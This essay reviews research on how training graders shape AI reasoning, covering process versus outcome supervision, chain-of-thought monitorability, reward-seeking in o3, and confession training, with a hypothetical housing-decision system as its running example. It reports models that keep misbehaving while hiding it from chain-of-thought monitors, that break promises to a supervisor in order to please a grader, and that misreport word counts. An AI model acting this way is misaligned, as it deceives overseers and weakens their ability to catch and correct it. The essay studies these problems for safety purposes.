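Suppose the company that built the city's housing system collects the letters reviewers rejected and trains the next version on them. The reviewers' rule for accepting letters is now also a rule for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same input, a grader scores them, and training makes the outputs that scored above average more likely. A rejected letter gets a low score, so training moves the model toward whatever the accepted letters had in common, which could be better judgment or just a more confident tone.

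The effect of training depends largely on what the grader scores. Suppose a model must calculate the yearly income of two adults who earn $1,700 and $800 a month. It writes that they earn $2,400 a month together, and that 12 × $2,400 is $30,000. Both steps are wrong, since the wages add up to $2,500 and 12 × $2,400 is $28,800. But the errors cancel, and $30,000 is the right answer. Under outcome supervision, which scores only the answer, the solution gets full reward, and training reinforces two mistakes that will rarely cancel again. Under process supervision, which scores the steps, the grader marks the first step as wrong.

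### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on school word problems. For the outcome version, a language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right answer. For the process version, they trained the same model to imitate human-written solutions.

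The two versions got almost the same share of answers wrong, 23.5 percent for outcome supervision and 22.3 percent for process supervision. When people checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each version, they found mistakes in 19.8 percent of the outcome version's solutions and 11.4 percent of the process version's. These estimates are rough. The outcome version's rate was 7.9 percent if both annotators had to see the mistake and 31.7 percent if one was enough.

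One problem was to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on outcomes did the arithmetic correctly and answered 12, but its working included the nonsensical statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". That does no harm to someone who needs the number, but it would not help a child learning how to solve the problem.

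Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which are separate models that score solutions. One was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed with people's labels of individual steps 85 percent of the time and with the answer labels only 77 percent of the time. Recognizing a good step was probably easier for it than working out the answer. When the researchers used such a model's scores as the reward, instead of the correctness of the answer, the share of right answers with mistakes in their reasoning fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. They doubt that this would happen as readily in other fields, where bad steps more often help to produce a result that people rate highly.

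Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used far more human feedback on harder problems. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. From these labels, a reward model learned to estimate the probability $p_i$ that each step $i$ is correct, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying them:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

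If the process-supervised reward model gave the two steps in the wages example probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the solution would score their product, 0.02, even though its answer is right. The researchers had a language model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This solved 78.2 percent of the test problems. On 234 questions from newly published science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised model picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome-supervised one.

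Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where the solutions were the same. However, Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows that step labels make a better checker, but not what happens to a model's reasoning when the model is rewarded for satisfying that checker.

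### Does rewarding only the answer improve the reasoning?

Developers now commonly train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this improves the reasoning too, even though the program never reads it. Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts that use correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is $p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$. Compared with that average, the two kinds of attempt earn

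$$\text{correct: } (1-p)(\alpha-\beta) \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } -p(\alpha-\beta)$$

So training favors correct reasoning whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. If $p$ is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3, the average reward is 0.54. Attempts with correct reasoning average 0.36 above that, and flawed ones average 0.24 below it. But a third of the right answers in this example come from flawed reasoning, and training reinforces those attempts as strongly as sound ones.

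The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be small. In the earlier example of 1,000 cities, the sound method was right in 95 percent of familiar cases and the shortcut in 90 percent, so a reward for right answers would barely favor the sound method. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can even be negative if a model has picked up a bad habit that happens to give right answers. Training would then strengthen the habit.

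The formula also implies that the pressure disappears once every attempt at a question gets the right answer, because all the attempts then earn the same reward. Something like this seems to have happened when Wen and colleagues trained their own model. After 180 training steps, it answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

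Their main test is more encouraging. They had a Qwen model attempt recent contest problems up to 1,024 times each, before and after answer-only training. An attempt counted only if the answer was right and another AI model judged the reasoning to be right too. The trained version did better at every number of attempts. But it did no better than the original on a set that included many physics problems, which its training had not covered.

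A model can write correct reasoning without relying on it to reach its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model only on whether its answers are correct makes it rely on the reasoning it writes. They cut off the chain of thought after each token and measured how likely the model's final answer already was. If the answer was as likely after the first few words as at the end, the rest of the reasoning had little influence. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, without the question, to see whether it could settle on an answer.

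Researchers trained a small Qwen model on 40 tasks. The reasoning's influence fell on 19 of them, and on 17 the reasoning became a poorer guide for a second model. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the reasoning ended up with little influence, the model learned about as well when the researchers trained it to answer directly, so it apparently didn't need the reasoning. This fits METR's view that reasoning is most trustworthy when a model cannot do the task without it. It is also compatible with Wen and colleagues' result, since contest problems are hard to solve without working them out.

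Yu and colleagues then added a reward for each of the two measures. Both measures improved, and accuracy was as good as with answer-only training. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Still, the influence reward has an advantage over a reward for convincing steps, because it would be harder to earn through wording alone.

### Training a checker of proofs

Answer-only rewards are no use for written proofs, which have no final number to compare. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a checker. It read a proof, listed the faults and gave a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward depended on how close this came to an expert's score $s$:

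$$R = 1 - |s' - s|$$

This was outcome supervision for the checker, so when a proof was flawed, the checker could earn full reward for the right score even if it invented the faults. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the faults existed and justified the score, and multiplied the first checker's reward by the result. The average quality of the first checker's fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate.

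The second checker also measured that improvement, so the first may partly have learned to produce what the second rated highly. More reassuringly, the two checkers entirely replaced human graders in the last two rounds of training, and their labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

Shao and colleagues then used the checker to train a model to write proofs. At first the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the checker easily found flaws. So they had it assess each proof after writing it, and gave 76 percent of the reward for the proof and 24 percent for the assessment. A worthless proof could still earn the model 24 percent of the reward if it described the faults accurately, but earned nothing if it called the proof perfect. Human experts graded the finished model's proofs on two contests. With a great deal of computation, it solved five of the six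 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90.

Process supervision suits proofs because the reasoning is what people want from the model, so the main danger is a checker that misses mistakes. The housing letter is different because it describes a decision the system has already made, and training can improve the letter without changing the decision.

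### When a penalty changes only the writing

Suppose the housing system mentions an applicant's postcode in its chain of thought before refusing the application, and the developer starts to penalize any reasoning that mentions postcodes. The system can earn the same reward by ignoring postcodes or by using them without mentioning them. If it learns to do the latter, the refusals based on postcode continue, and the overseer can no longer spot them by reading the chain of thought.

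Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that training a model to make its reasoning shorter, more valid or less offensive might also make that reasoning a less faithful account of how the model decides. They drew on a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which monitors that read the chain of thought caught misbehavior more effectively than monitors that saw only actions. Baker and colleagues also found that strong training pressure on the chain of thought could produce a model that still misbehaved but no longer wrote about it.

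When developers reward only the final answer, nothing directly penalizes what the model writes beforehand, so its chain of thought can contain an intention to misbehave that the model would never show in its answer. But Korbak and colleagues describe several ways training can still affect the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers may make its reasoning more pleasant too. People who rate answers may be influenced by reasoning they can see. And if developers repeatedly use the chain of thought to find cheating, fix the training tasks and retrain, they may end up selecting models whose reasoning does not reveal the cheating.

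The paper advises developers to measure how well they can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release the model. If monitoring gets harder during training, they might go back to an earlier version. The paper does not call for a ban on rewarding or penalizing reasoning, though. Developers might accept process supervision if it made a model behave much better and monitoring only slightly harder. The paper makes no recommendation on whether to show users the full reasoning. Showing it would let them report problems, but it would also put companies under pressure to make the reasoning look harmless.

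*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), however, reports that explicitly training models to write reasoning that a monitor can use made them easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had become less informative. It is not yet clear how well the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training could also teach a model the more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behavior.

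To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

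| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's 87 percent is close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. It became honest mainly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

A reward-seeking model graded on its reasons has an incentive to write whatever reasons the grader likes. More training may not fix this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly guesses the grader's preferences gets as much reward as one that shares the developer's goals, so training cannot penalize it. Reading the chain of thought helps only partly. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases but acted to please it in 39 to 42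 percent.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of such a model being right for the wrong reason. A model sees that it could cheat on a programming test, works out that a grader would probably notice, and writes honest code. The code deserves to pass, but the model's honesty depends on believing that someone is checking.

This kind of training may not always produce reward-seeking. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. The o3 trend also varied from task to task, and the o3 versions studied had none of the safety training that a released model receives.

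A trait can spread even when the grader doesn't reward it, if it tends to occur in outputs that score well. Suppose half of the housing system's letters cite a regulation, and reviewers accept 80 percent of those letters but only 60 percent of the others. If the company trains each new version to imitate the accepted letters, the share that cite a regulation rises to 57 percent after one round and 95 percent after ten, though no rule requires one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simple simulation in which traits correlated with reward became more common although the reward did not depend on them.

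Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) proposes a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. A related post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. That seems plausible, since guessing what the grader will reward could help on every task, while a trick for one kind of task helps little on others. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that training can favor self-serving reasoning even when the reward ignores the reasoning, so leaving the chain of thought out of the reward may not keep it honest.

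### Paying for an honest report

One response is to reward honesty separately from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a "confession" after its answer. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

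In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a supposed word count after each sentence, but it labeled the 11-word opening sentence "12". In its confession, it wrote that the sentence did not seem to have 12 words and that it had not met the requirement.

Boaz Barak and colleagues at OpenAI (quoted in Willison 2026) compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can report itself and still keep any reward it earned by misbehaving. The method relies on the truth being easier to tell than a convincing lie. To test this, OpenAI trained the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model's answers fooled the grader more and more often, but its confessions became more accurate.

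Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the chance that the model broke an instruction and did not confess averaged 4.4 percent. This appears to be a share of all answers, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations.

Most of the missed violations came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. That is a serious limit for the postcode case, because a system may not be able to report that postcodes affect its decisions. Karvonen and colleagues found that models predicted their own behavior no better than another model did. Confessions also don't prevent misbehavior, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept.

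The method would probably stop working if overseers punished the system for what it confessed. Suppose the city canceled every decision whose confession admitted a bad reason, and the company then trained the system on those cancellations. Confessing would lower the system's reward, so it could learn to confess less. The city could use confessions to decide which files to investigate, but it would have to keep the results out of the system's training, or at least make sure they never lowered the reward for an answer that came with an honest confession.

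### Writing for the judge

Accepting or rejecting a system's outputs does not change the system. An overseer's test for good reasons therefore works as well on the thousandth output as on the first, provided the outputs stay similar. Once the overseer's verdicts are used to train the system, it learns to pass the test, and passing gradually becomes weaker evidence that its reasons are good.

Agencies are in a similar position when courts review their reasons, though this is only an analogy. The judges are like graders, and those who practice what Murphy calls "cheating" are lenient. An agency that loses in court learns what kind of explanation judges accept and can write the next one accordingly. The court may then be unable to tell whether the agency has reconsidered its decision or only written a better defense, as with the SEC's second *Chenery* order. A developer has the same difficulty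 with a model that has learned to satisfy its grader.

The comparison also has limits. Agencies often changed the decision itself after a remand, which Elliott attributed mainly to officials having to look at the problem again. Training only makes some kinds of output more likely, without making the model reconsider old decisions. Courts also review a small fraction of an agency's decisions, while a model may receive millions of scores during training, so it has many more chances to learn what its grader overlooks.

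The internal emails in the census case were revealing partly because officials had not written them to persuade a judge. A chain of thought is useful to an overseer for much the same reason, as long as nobody scores it. If officials knew a judge would grade every email, they would probably write more carefully and settle sensitive matters by phone.

Some checks are safer to use in training than others. The company could train the housing system to cite only regulations that exist, because a program can look up each citation and reject invented ones. The test in which the city changes an applicant's postcode and runs the file again is riskier to use. If the company trained on the city's test files, the system could learn to treat those files fairly without changing how it treats other applicants. The city could avoid this by keeping its test files secret and replacing them regularly.
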